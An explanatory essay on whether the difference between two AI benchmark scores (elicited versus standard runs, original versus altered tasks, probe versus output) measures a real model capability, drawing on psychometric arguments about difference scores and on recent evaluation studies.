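# Does the gap between two scores measure a real capability of an AI model?

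## What a gap between two scores is, and three claims made about it

AI evaluators often test a language model twice on the same kind of task, changing some condition between the tests, and subtract one score from the other. They mostly call the result a gap. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits with tests, call it a difference score. The two scores used to calculate the gap are its component scores.

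A model might answer 50% of a set of questions correctly in a standard run, and 60% after somebody writes a better prompt for it. Both scores are fairly unproblematic as records of how many questions the model got right under stated conditions. It is less clear what the 10-point gap measures. The gap may reflect ability that the model had all along but did not show the first time, or it may reflect the prompt, which might have raised any model's score by about as much. It could also be luck, since a model rarely gives exactly the same answers twice. This matters because evaluators use such gaps to set safety margins and to argue that a benchmark has leaked into a model's training data.

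### Two kinds of gap

Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for risks, and its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, sampling several answers and keeping the best, and scaffolds, which are programs that call the model repeatedly and guide it through a task. The elicitation gap is the elicited score minus the score from a standard run on the same tasks, so here the standard score is the lower one. AISI describes the purpose of elicitation as unlocking "latent" abilities, which interprets the gap before anyone has measured it.

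The research organisation METR had a similar purpose in its guidelines for evaluators (METR, 2024). It wanted a score to cover everything a model could do with a plausible amount of further work on it, so it separated "spurious" failures from "real" ones. If a bug cuts off the task instructions, the failure is spurious, and the evaluator should repair it or even count it as a success. Wrong reasoning about a tricky technical concept is a real failure, and should still count as one if it remains in the final test. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures divide this way.

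The size of an elicitation gap depends a good deal on where the evaluator starts. In an experiment published alongside the guidelines, METR (2024) ran a series of agents on 195 tasks. The raw version of GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on 5%. The version of June 2023 succeeded on 30% with a simple scaffold. METR then added better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step, which raised the success rate to 38%. Even with a fairly large set of tasks and "nontrivial effort", that last rise of 8 points was not statistically significant, and the gap in the example above is only 10. Two publicly available agent programs also did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so even the "standard" score depends on which program the evaluator chooses.

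Larger gaps can come from settings that most readers of a leaderboard never see. One example involves ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, the program that connects a model to the test. The model scored 38.3% once OpenAI let it keep its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised long histories instead of dropping the oldest part, as the official harness had done.

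A standard score can also be the higher of the two. This happens when evaluators compare a familiar benchmark with a fresh or altered version because they suspect the model saw the familiar one during training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares models' scores on 89 programming tasks with their scores on edited versions that have slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the edited tasks, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper suggests that models may overfit to particular benchmarks. That may well be right, but scores would also drop if the edits happened to make the tasks harder.

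*AlgoBench* (2026) subtracts a model's score on altered programming problems from its score on the originals and calls the difference the "contamination gap", a name that assumes its cause. The paper takes this gap to quantify how much of a model's performance can come from memorisation. For GPT-4o the gap was 38.2 points on problems from 2020 and 23.1 on problems from 2024. It shrank mainly because the score on the original problems fell by 18.6 points, while the score on the altered ones fell by only about 3.5. Memorisation of older problems would explain that pattern, but it does less to explain the 23.1 points that remain on the newest problems, which had the least time to enter training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more cautious about a well-known earlier comparison between the school mathematics test GSM8K and a newly written counterpart, GSM1K. The drops in score varied between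 model families and went along with statistical signs of exposure, but the comparison did not rule out every explanation other than contamination.

### Three claims about the gap

Evaluators make three different claims on the strength of such numbers, and often do not separate them:

- (a) The higher score is the better estimate of the model's capability, that is, of what it would reliably succeed at if it tried.
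- (b) The gap measures how much ability went unshown in the run with the lower score.
- (c) The gap is a trait of its own. Models differ in it, and knowing a model's gap helps to predict something else about the model.

Claim (a) is reversed when the gap is between familiar and altered tasks. The lower score is then supposed to be the better estimate, and the gap is supposed to measure how much recall raised the familiar score. Claim (c) requires a model-by-condition interaction, meaning that the change of conditions moves different models' scores by different amounts. If better prompting gave every model 10 points, the gap would be real but would not distinguish one model from another.

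*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) makes claims (b) and (c) about the same gap. Its "inarticulate gap" is a model's accuracy on grammar as measured from the probabilities it assigns, minus its accuracy when a prompt asks about grammar. The paper calls this difference "hidden competence", which is claim (b). It also finds that the gaps for particular languages correlate across six model families (0.412, where 1 would be perfect agreement), but it attributes this agreement to properties of the languages, so the correlation does not support (c). A correlation of 0.603 between a model's gap before and after the later stages of training comes closer to supporting (c). Base models, which have not had that later training, also show a gap, which the paper attributes to a mismatch between the two test formats. In one family, the gap for the languages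 with the most training text shrinks from 0.473 in the smallest model to 0.070 in the largest.

Claim (a) can be true while (b) and (c) are false. Suppose models A and B both score 50% in a standard run, and a better prompt raises A to 60% and B to 70%. Suppose also that with the best possible help A would reliably solve 80% of the tasks and B 72%, although no evaluator could know this. For both models, the higher score is the better estimate. But the standard run missed 30 points of A's ability and 22 of B's, while the gaps are only 10 and 20. The gaps are too small and in the wrong order, so anyone who read them as unshown ability would worry about the wrong model. Now suppose another prompt, about equally good on average, raises A by 19 points and B by 9. Each elicited score is still a better estimate than 50%, but each model's gap has changed with the prompt, so the gap is not a stable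 trait of either model.

Something like this shows up in real scores. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its private reasoning and condenses long conversations. The headline figures in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* are 62.7% and 99.9%, but they come from different settings of reasoning effort, which governs how much the model reasons before it acts. Matching the settings and subtracting gives this:

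| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Suppose that the higher score is the better estimate of what Astra can do in these games. That estimate barely changes with effort, but the gap more than doubles. The higher score is close to the maximum, where differences are compressed (a ceiling effect; the same compression near chance level is a floor effect), so the gap changes almost entirely because the lower score does. It still seems fine to say that a low-effort run in the Standard harness left about 80 points unshown, but it is hard to treat the gap as a property of Astra when there are six of them. The ceiling also limits comparisons between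 models. A model that starts at 90% has only 10 points of headroom, the distance from its score to the maximum, so it cannot gain 35 points however much ability it was concealing.

Claim (a) doesn't always hold either. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), by authors from Oxford and the companies Martian and ThoughtWorks, argues that single runs understate what models can do, but it also corrects for the opposite error, which is that the maximum of several noisy scores is too high. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and an evaluator tries twenty prompts that make no difference, the best of the twenty runs will score about 59% on average. Chance alone can therefore produce nearly all of the 10-point gap. METR's guidelines guard against this by having evaluators develop their prompts on one set of tasks and take the score from another.

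There is also a dispute about what the better estimate measures. OpenAI recommends the settings behind the higher score because they match its own products, which is reasonable, though OpenAI is arguing for its own model. ARC Prize reports both scores because they answer separate questions, namely how models compare through the same minimal interface and how well a model does with its maker's features. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates what identifies the system under test, such as its name, version and architecture, from its operational context, such as tools, settings and token budget. By that division, everything that changed between 13.3% and 38.3% was context. Published work often omits this context. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed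 whether reasoning was switched on or off. The paper argues that a capability claim without such details is really a claim about a testing configuration.

### What a score needs before it measures something

Psychologists met most of these problems earlier, and AI evaluators now use their terms. A construct is a property that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats model capabilities as constructs. Evaluators infer mathematical reasoning, for example, from scores on several mathematics benchmarks.

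A score's reliability is the share of its variation across the compared models that is not measurement error. If twenty models take a test twice and the differences between them are nearly the same both times, the test is reliable for those twenty. A gap between two scores includes the errors of both, so it can be much less reliable than either score.

Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it is named for. A test can be reliable without being valid. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings hardly change from run to run, but whose scores measure memorisation because its items came from a popular tutorial site that the top-scoring models had in their training data. The chapter's own definition of validity is strict, requiring that the property exist and that variation in it cause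 the variation in the scores. For claim (b), this would mean that models differ in how much ability they don't show, and that these differences cause the differences in their gaps.

In practice, researchers rely heavily on two kinds of evidence that a test measures a particular property. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same property, as when two mathematics benchmarks rank models in much the same order. Discriminant validity is distinctness from measures of other properties, so a mathematics benchmark should agree less with a history quiz than with another mathematics benchmark. Ordinary benchmarks do not reliably show discriminant validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed with one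 another as strongly as benchmarks with the same label. The accuracy score on BBQ, which is meant to measure social bias, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. If gaps measure a trait, a model with a large gap in mathematics should presumably tend to have a large one in coding too, and the size of its gap should not simply reflect the lower of the two scores.

Incremental validity is what a score adds to the prediction of an outcome when other scores are already known. For example, someone who knows a model's standard score and wants to predict how many software bugs it will fix at a company can ask whether the gap improves the forecast. Different tests of validity can disagree. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a group of economic benchmarks did not form a distinct factor, but that a representation with several factors predicted scores on them slightly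 better than a single general index did. A gap could also pass one test and fail another, so it matters which test its defenders have in mind.

Most benchmarks are published without much of this groundwork. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with many possible meanings or no clear one. That leaves roughly four benchmarks in ten with a widely agreed definition, or about three in ten if the 47.8% is a share of all benchmarks, as the paper states elsewhere. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured its construct, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures concern single scores. Subtracting one score from another leaves any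 confusion about the construct in place and raises the further question of what the difference measures.

Some evaluators say the gap measures ability that the model has but does not show, so they treat a large gap as a warning about what better elicitation would bring out. Sceptics in the psychometric tradition reply that the gap adds no information to the two scores. A third view is that the gap reflects the test conditions and provides little information about the model.

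## The view that the gap measures ability the model has but does not show

People who read a gap as unshown ability usually distinguish competence, which is what a system can do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for speakers of a language in 1965, and in 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to comparisons between people and machines. A student can do well on an exam without competence by cheating, or do badly despite knowing the material by panicking. On this view, a low-scoring run is like the panicking student's exam, and the gap measures ability that the model has but did not show in that run.

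Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence and performance without assuming that models have human-like knowledge. Competence is the computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance is how close the behaviour comes to that standard. They think researchers apply this distinction mostly when a model does well, by asking whether it really has the ability. When a model does badly, researchers tend to conclude that it lacks the ability and overlook auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure outside the ability under test.

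An extra demand in the task is one such factor. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested six models in two ways. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "are" and "is". Alternatively, the researcher can put the same words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next, which requires the model to report on language as well as to use it. The direct comparison generally gave similar or better results, and the two methods agreed less the further the prompt strayed from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failure on such prompts can't establish that a model lacks a piece of grammar. (The "inarticulate gap" from the previous section comes from the same contrast.)

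Researchers can occasionally see what stops a model from showing an ability. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments by Nanda and colleagues (2022) on networks that learned modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. The networks formed a general method for adding while they still held memorised answers to their training problems. These memorised answers kept scores on new problems low until further training removed the memorised answers. The networks therefore seem to have had an ability that they didn't show.

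Deciding which demands are auxiliary is often harder. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that models did worse on letter-string analogies when the alphabet was scrambled, and took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues (2024) replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which language models do badly without tools. If counting is auxiliary, the drop is weak evidence about analogy. But a critic could say that keeping track of positions is part of solving this kind of analogy. Millière and Rathkopf would call a failure auxiliary if it is caused by parts of the system that don't contribute to its successes. This test is sensible, but it requires knowledge of the model's workings that evaluators seldom have and that two scores don't provide.

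### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give a more exact account of capability in the sense of claim (a), as reliable success when the model tries. They don't assume that the model is an agent. People say that a detector can pick up a particle without thinking that it wants to, and the account is meant to apply to language models in the same way.

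The account depends on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, the calculation that turns a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) into a score for every possible next token. They treat everything else, including the system prompt, the sampling method and any filters, as a background condition.

They are also concerned with general abilities. A baseball player who can hit home runs may still miss the next pitch. A failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, while reliable success under suitable conditions is strong evidence that it has one. This supports claim (a), that the higher score is the better estimate. Claim (b) also requires that the model failed in the lower-scoring run because it did not try or something blocked the attempt, not because it tried and failed.

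There must also be a limit on what the background conditions may contribute. A harness that looked up every answer online would raise the score, but nobody would attribute those answers to the core function.

Conditional accounts of ability also face an older problem, the Lehrer–Chisholm objection. Someone with a severe fear of snakes might easily pick one up if he tried, yet be unable to bring himself to try. It sounds wrong to say that he can pick one up. A language model might be in a similar position with a fact it has stored but never produces.

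### Answers that a model ranks highly but does not give

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts of this kind. They asked three models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) roughly 1,700 questions on four relations: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. For each question they collected the model's default answer and 1,000 sampled ones. The reference answer did not come up for 64% of questions, and in those cases they added it. Another language model then marked every answer as right or wrong.

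Next, they took several methods of scoring answers and calculated how well each one separated right from wrong. The knowledge score, K, is the share of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, in which the right answer gets the higher score:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

A stricter score, K*, is 1 when K is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. Three of the scoring methods were external, meaning they used only the model's output probabilities. They were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the verdict "correct" when the model is asked whether the answer is right. The internal method was a probe, a small classifier that estimates whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations as it processes the question and answer. Gekhman and colleagues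 define hidden knowledge as an internal K significantly higher than the best external K.

In their example, they asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability of generating an answer ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, and the length-adjusted probability ranked two. Asking Gemma for a verdict ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight.

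In all 12 combinations of model and relation, the probe's K was higher than the best external K, by 40% on average. The average was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These are percentages of the external score, not percentage points, so a low external score makes the gap look larger.

For some questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The paper gives the share of such questions as 9% in one place and 7.2% in another, where it also requires the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%. That condition should exclude almost nothing, since an answer with a 1% chance would almost certainly appear in 1,000 attempts. Luck is unlikely to explain either figure because the lists of candidate answers are long, averaging more than 200 for the marriage questions.

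Whether the model has a capability in these cases depends on the account. If competence is whatever the system's internal workings could support under ideal conditions, the model probably has it. This is much less clear on the conditional account, because asking a model for an answer 1,000 times seems a fair way to get it to try, and it fails every time. The model may have the capability to recognise the answer but not to give it.

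### Whether the probe finds the answer or learns it

A probe is itself a trained model, so it might learn the answers instead of finding them. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues used a linear classifier, which can do little calculation of its own. They trained it on 2,000 separate questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriages, they made sure that no one asked about in training was the answer to a test question. They also trained it only on questions the model had answered correctly by default, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one from the same model. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows anything about a question, which is of little help in choosing between answers. They didn't test whether this would have happened.

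These precautions make it unlikely that the probe memorised the test answers. They do less to rule out that the probe learned to judge such answers from 2,000 labelled examples, and so combined information in a way that the model does not. The external methods had no such training. Part of the gap may therefore measure the benefit of a small amount of supervised training.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) strengthens this worry. In a test with exact labels, it compares a probe with the margin between a model's output scores for "yes" and "no". Without any training, the margin ranked valid items above invalid ones with a score of 0.887 to 0.980, where 1 is perfect. The probe improved that score by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. When models generated their own answers, a classifier using ten surface features of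 the answer text matched or beat the probes in transfer tests. The paper concludes that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output.

The verdict score in *Inside-Out* is much like that margin, and the probe still beat it in every setting. Both results could be right, since answering questions about obscure record labels is a different task from a controlled test of validity. Another possibility is that the probe in *Inside-Out* picked up surface cues, which the paper does not rule out because it compares the probe only with scores derived from output probabilities. Comparing the probe with surface features on the same 1,700 questions would help settle this.

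*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* also shows how a small fault can produce a large gap. A model can rank valid items above invalid ones and still answer "yes" to nearly everything if all its scores lean towards "yes". Correcting the lean with a single constant raised accuracy from 50% to 81% for the smallest model and from 85% to 94% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Across 90 prompt configurations of five models, behaviour varied with the size of the lean, while the ranking barely changed. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped mostly by removing the lean. The smallest model's 31-point gain fits the view that the gap is unshown ability, since the model already had the information. But the size of the gap depends largely on how far the scores lean, so two models with equally good rankings could have very different gaps.

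Another doubt is whether a model's internal activations encode truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports experiments that corrupted a model's internal states at successive layers to see which ones an answer depended on. True answers relied on nearly the same processing as false answers that the model strongly associated with the subject. The paper concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something stored, not whether it is true. "BMW" for the Volvo B58 looks like this kind of false association, and the probe handled it correctly, but it is only one question.

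Related work suggests that probes may have no special access to a model's knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a study by Xiao and colleagues (2025) in which predictors trained on records of past answers did about as well as probes built for a particular model. Such predictors might succeed just by identifying which questions are easy. That explanation does not apply to K, because K compares answers to the same question. K is more open to the criticism in *LUMOS* (2026) that studies of internal knowledge rarely check what the model saw in training. If nobody knows whether a fact was in the training data, it is hard to tell a stored fact from a well-informed guess.

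### Checking an answer and producing one

A different kind of gap needs no probe. A model produces several answers, scores them itself and keeps the ones it scores highest. If the remaining answers are better on average, then the model had information about their quality that it wasn't using when it wrote them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation–verification gap as

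gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that generates answers and g is the model that checks them. J is average accuracy, u_g is the checker's score for an answer, and w turns scores into weights, for example 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. f[w(u_g)] is the generator's output after filtering. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much accuracy the model gains from checking its own answers.

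Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest gain possible and then averages over prompts. If 40% of a model's answers to a question are right before filtering and 55% after, the gap on that question is 15 points. The largest possible gain was 60 points, so the relative gap is 15/60, or 25%.

They sampled 128 answers to each question from two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, using base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. The smallest models, and also Llama-2 7B, had gaps of zero or below with nearly every method of checking, although they got a fair number of answers right. Medium-sized and large models always had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasoning before scoring an answer. But when the score was just the probability of the word "Correct", even some models with 14 or 32 billion parameters had a gap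 of zero or below.

With some methods of checking, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computing used in pre-training. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in computing adds about the same amount to the relative gap, and that this amount differs between model families. They found no similar trend in the absolute gap.

The gap depends on the quality of the checking as well as on what there is to find, so a larger gap in larger models doesn't necessarily mean that they leave more ability unshown. Unshown ability can't be negative, so a negative gap must mean that the filter threw away good answers. Song and colleagues also had one model check another's answers, and a stronger checker produced a larger gap for the same generator. The generator's ability hadn't changed, so at least in these cross-model tests the gap can't measure how much the generator left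 unshown. The gap might also rise with computing because larger models are better at checking.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked the same question about factual knowledge. They largely avoided the problem of unknown training data by inventing 150 facts, such as a cure for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models, two from each of four families, on these facts, showing them only plain statements of each one. The models then had to supply the answer, accept a right answer and reject a wrong one.

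All the models learned to verify facts before they could generate them. For a while they could confirm facts well above chance but produce almost none of them. The gap usually closed with more training, though it lasted to the end in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off higher. This is perhaps the paper's best evidence for unshown knowledge, because the models had once been able to state these facts and clearly retained some trace of them after they no longer could.

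The pattern also appeared in commercial models. Asked about the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. More reasoning didn't close gaps like this. (Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the open ones, so the two kinds of accuracy don't start from the same place.)

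However, Davidson and colleagues recommend treating verification and generation as distinct capabilities that develop differently in training, rather than as a single competence that generation fails to express. Their experiment on changed facts supports this well. They replaced the answer to an invented fact with a new one and trained the models on the new version. The models then produced only the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. Similarly, in tests on real music charts, commercial models more often wrongly accepted a song for a given rank if it had held that rank in a neighbouring week. A model that accepts two incompatible answers seems to be responding partly to familiarity. If so, part of its verification score doesn't reflect knowledge that it could have expressed by answering.

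### An ability that appears before prompts can reach it

The clearest experiment in favour of the view used a much simpler system. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. To draw one, a model had to combine what it had learned about size with what it had learned about colour.

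With ordinary prompts, some of five training runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, and others never succeeded. Park and colleagues also tried two interventions on models saved at earlier points in training. One added or subtracted the components of the model's activations for concepts such as blue. The other exaggerated the prompt, asking for a more intense blue than required. Both interventions worked in every run from about 6,000 steps onward.

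The interventions failed before about 6,000 steps, so something in the model must have changed at that point. This counts against the possible objection that the interventions, rather than the model, produced the blue circle. Different methods also gave the same timing for the change. The researchers also put the finished model's prompt-processing part into earlier versions of the same model, and this began to work at about the same time. They infer that the models first learn to combine the concepts and only later learn to connect that ability to the prompt.

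They found a similar pattern in photographs of celebrities. The training data left out women wearing hats, and ordinary prompts never got the model to produce them over two million training steps. Intervening on the model's activations produced them from around 500,000 steps. As in the snake case, the ability seems to be present, but ordinary prompts never elicit it. The authors acknowledge that their set-up is simple and that most of the evidence comes from synthetic images, and they offer the general claim about generative models as a hypothesis.

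### Whether different methods find the same gap

The case for an unshown ability is strong in the circle experiment mainly because several quite different methods uncover it at the same time. Studies of language models have so far found little agreement of this kind, and some of the published numbers are evidence against an unshown ability.

Gekhman and colleagues also used their probe to pick the best of 1,000 sampled answers. If the gap in K measures knowledge that the model has but does not express, one might expect the models with the largest gaps to gain the most from this selection. The table shows each model's K gap, the accuracy of its default answer, and the accuracy of the answer that the probe picked. The figure for Mistral assumes that the reported 40% is a plain average over the three models.

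| Model | Gap in K | Default answer | Probe's pick | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14% | 22.1% | 25.4% | 3.3 |
| Mistral-7B | about 49% | 18.8% | 22.0% | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57% | 22.7% | 23.7% | 1.0 |

Gemma has the largest gap but gains the least. Both can be true because K counts all the pairs, while picking an answer depends only on which one ranks first. Gemma also gains the least when the researchers add the reference answer to the list, so right answers missing from its samples don't fully explain the small gain. A safety evaluator who wanted to know which of these models had the most unexpressed knowledge would therefore get opposite answers from the same probe, depending on whether they used it to measure the gap or to pick answers.

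The gap also depends on which score is used as the lower one. Llama's gap is small because Llama is good at judging answers when prompted for a verdict, but its probe leads the other two external scores by considerably more. Song and colleagues similarly report that different ways of checking overlap only partly, and that combining them can help.

The methods are bound to disagree somewhat because they cover different cases. Filtering can't reveal anything about a question that the model never answers correctly, since there is no right answer to keep. *Inside-Out* finds its most striking examples on those questions. Defenders of the view can reasonably say that each method uncovers only part of the ability a model doesn't show, so every gap is a lower bound. That would explain why the sizes differ, but lower bounds can rank models in the wrong order, as they did for models A and B in the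 previous section.

The view still needs a study that measures the same models on the same questions with a probe, with self-checking and with better prompts. If the models with large gaps under one method also had large gaps under the others, and similar standard scores alone didn't account for this, unshown ability would be a natural explanation.

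## The view that the gap adds nothing to the scores it is made from

The gap is calculated from a model's two scores, so it can't contain information that they lack. Sceptics in the psychometric tradition start from this point, which holds whatever caused the gap. Even if a better prompt did reveal ability that the model hadn't shown before, they would say that the two scores already reflect this, and that subtracting one from the other only discards information.

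### What subtraction does to a prediction

Write H for the higher score, L for the lower score and D for the gap, so that D = H − L. Suppose an evaluator wants to predict an outcome Y, such as the percentage of software bugs that a model will fix at a company, and finds that the best linear prediction from the two scores is

Y = 5 + 0.2L + 0.6H

Adding the gap D as a third predictor can't improve a linear prediction from the two scores H and L, because any multiple of D is that multiple of H minus the same multiple of L.

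The prediction may well improve if the evaluator starts with L alone and then adds D. This looks like incremental validity for the gap. But H is the same as L + D, so the equation above can also take this form:

Y = 5 + 0.8L + 0.6D

For a model that scores 50 and then 60, both equations predict 51. D now has the coefficient that H had before, and adding D to L improves the prediction exactly as much as adding H would. A successful prediction therefore shows that the second test was worth running, but it doesn't show that the gap is a separate property, because the two scores predict just as well without being subtracted.

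A third version of the same equation is Y = 5 + 0.8H − 0.2D, in which the gap has a negative coefficient. Models with larger gaps do better than models with the same lower score, but worse than models with the same higher score. Both statements are true, so it makes little sense to ask which one gives the effect of the gap.

Much the same happens when the gap is the thing to be explained. An evaluator might ask whether larger models have larger gaps than smaller ones with the same standard score. *Nothing wrong about change*, a paper on cognitive training in people, points out that once the first score is in the regression, every other predictor has the same coefficient whether the outcome is the second score or the change. Only the first score's own coefficient differs, by exactly 1. To see why, take H = a + bL + cV, where V is any other predictor, and subtract L from both sides:

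D = a + (b − 1)L + cV

Whenever b is below 1, L gets a negative coefficient. This happened consistently in the paper's simulations, and a reader could easily have mistaken it for a tendency for low scorers to gain more, although the simulations included no such tendency.

This algebra covers only linear predictions. A ratio such as D/(100 − L), the share of the possible gain that a model achieved, might improve a linear prediction from H and L. That would mean the outcome depends nonlinearly on the two scores, and the evaluator could also model that relationship directly.

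### Why the gap often follows the lower score

An evaluator who looks at the gap alone may mostly be looking at the lower score. The covariance of D with L is the covariance of H with L minus the variance of L:

Cov(D, L) = r·SD_H·SD_L − SD_L²

Here r is the correlation between the two scores across models, and SD is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. Dividing by SD_D·SD_L gives the correlation:

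corr(D, L) = (r·SD_H − SD_L) / SD_D

SD_D = √(SD_H² + SD_L² − 2r·SD_H·SD_L)

Suppose that the lower scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 10 points, the higher scores have one of 5, and the correlation between them, r, is 0.8. Then the standard deviation of the gap, SD_D, is √45, or about 6.7, and the correlation between the gap and the lower score is (4 − 10)/6.7, or −0.89. Squaring this gives 0.8, so the lower score accounts for 80% of the variation in the gap. The other 20% is the part of the higher score that the lower score doesn't predict, including measurement error. The gap also has a correlation of −0.45 with the higher score, so models with large gaps tend to be weaker on both tests, which counts against reading a large gap as a sign of concealed strength.

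The gap's correlation with an outcome follows from the two scores in a similar way. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with performance at work, the gap in this example has a correlation of −0.37. The gap would account for 14% of the variation in performance, compared with 25% for either score alone and 28% for both together.

In the limiting case, every model reaches the same higher score, say 98%. Then D = 98 − L, the correlation is exactly −1, and ranking the models by gap just turns the ranking by lower score upside down. The ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra come close to this, with a correlation of about −0.999 between the gap and the lower score across the six settings of reasoning effort. (These are six settings of one model, not six models, but the arithmetic is the same.)

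Medical researchers have debated a similar case. According to the proportional recovery rule, most stroke patients regain a fixed share of the movement they have lost, about 70%. Several studies reported that patients' first scores explained more than 80% of the variance in recovery, and sometimes more than 90%. *Recovery after stroke* (Hope, Friston and colleagues, 2018) argues that these figures are probably inflated, because the correlation between first score and change becomes extreme whenever later scores vary much less than first scores. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* (Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues, 2022) defends the rule but uses the same formula for this correlation, and notes that two unrelated scores with equal spread give a value of −0.71.

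However, Goldsmith and colleagues limit the sceptics' case by pointing out that unrelated scores or random error would not normally make the second set of scores less spread out than the first, so a shrinking spread suggests a real change. In the worked example, the standard deviation fell from 10 to 5. The better prompt may have helped weak models more than strong ones, or the strong ones may have been too close to the maximum score to improve much. The correlation of −0.89 is therefore not just an artefact, and may describe how the prompt affected the group. But an evaluator who knows a single model's lower score still learns little more from its gap.

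A rule that predicts the gap from the lower score also predicts the higher score. If every model gains 70% of its headroom, the gap is D = 0.7(100 − L), so the higher score is H = 70 + 0.3L. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* shows that the two slopes, here 0.7 and 0.3, always add up to 1. The paper uses this to defend the rule, arguing that the two equations describe the same relationship. A sceptic about gaps could also use it to argue that the second equation is enough.

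### What Cronbach and Furby proposed instead

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Lita Furby (1970) made an early and thorough case against difference scores in *How We Should Measure "Change"*. They wrote about tests taken before and after a treatment, but extended the argument to differences between any two scores on a common scale. One of their main objections was that a raw gain is systematically related to measurement error. If bad luck lowers a model's score on the standard run by 3 points, its gap grows by 3 points. The same mechanism can mislead medical researchers. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes drug trials in which blood pressure seemed to fall most in the patients whose blood pressure was highest at the start, a pattern that disappeared under more suitable analysis.

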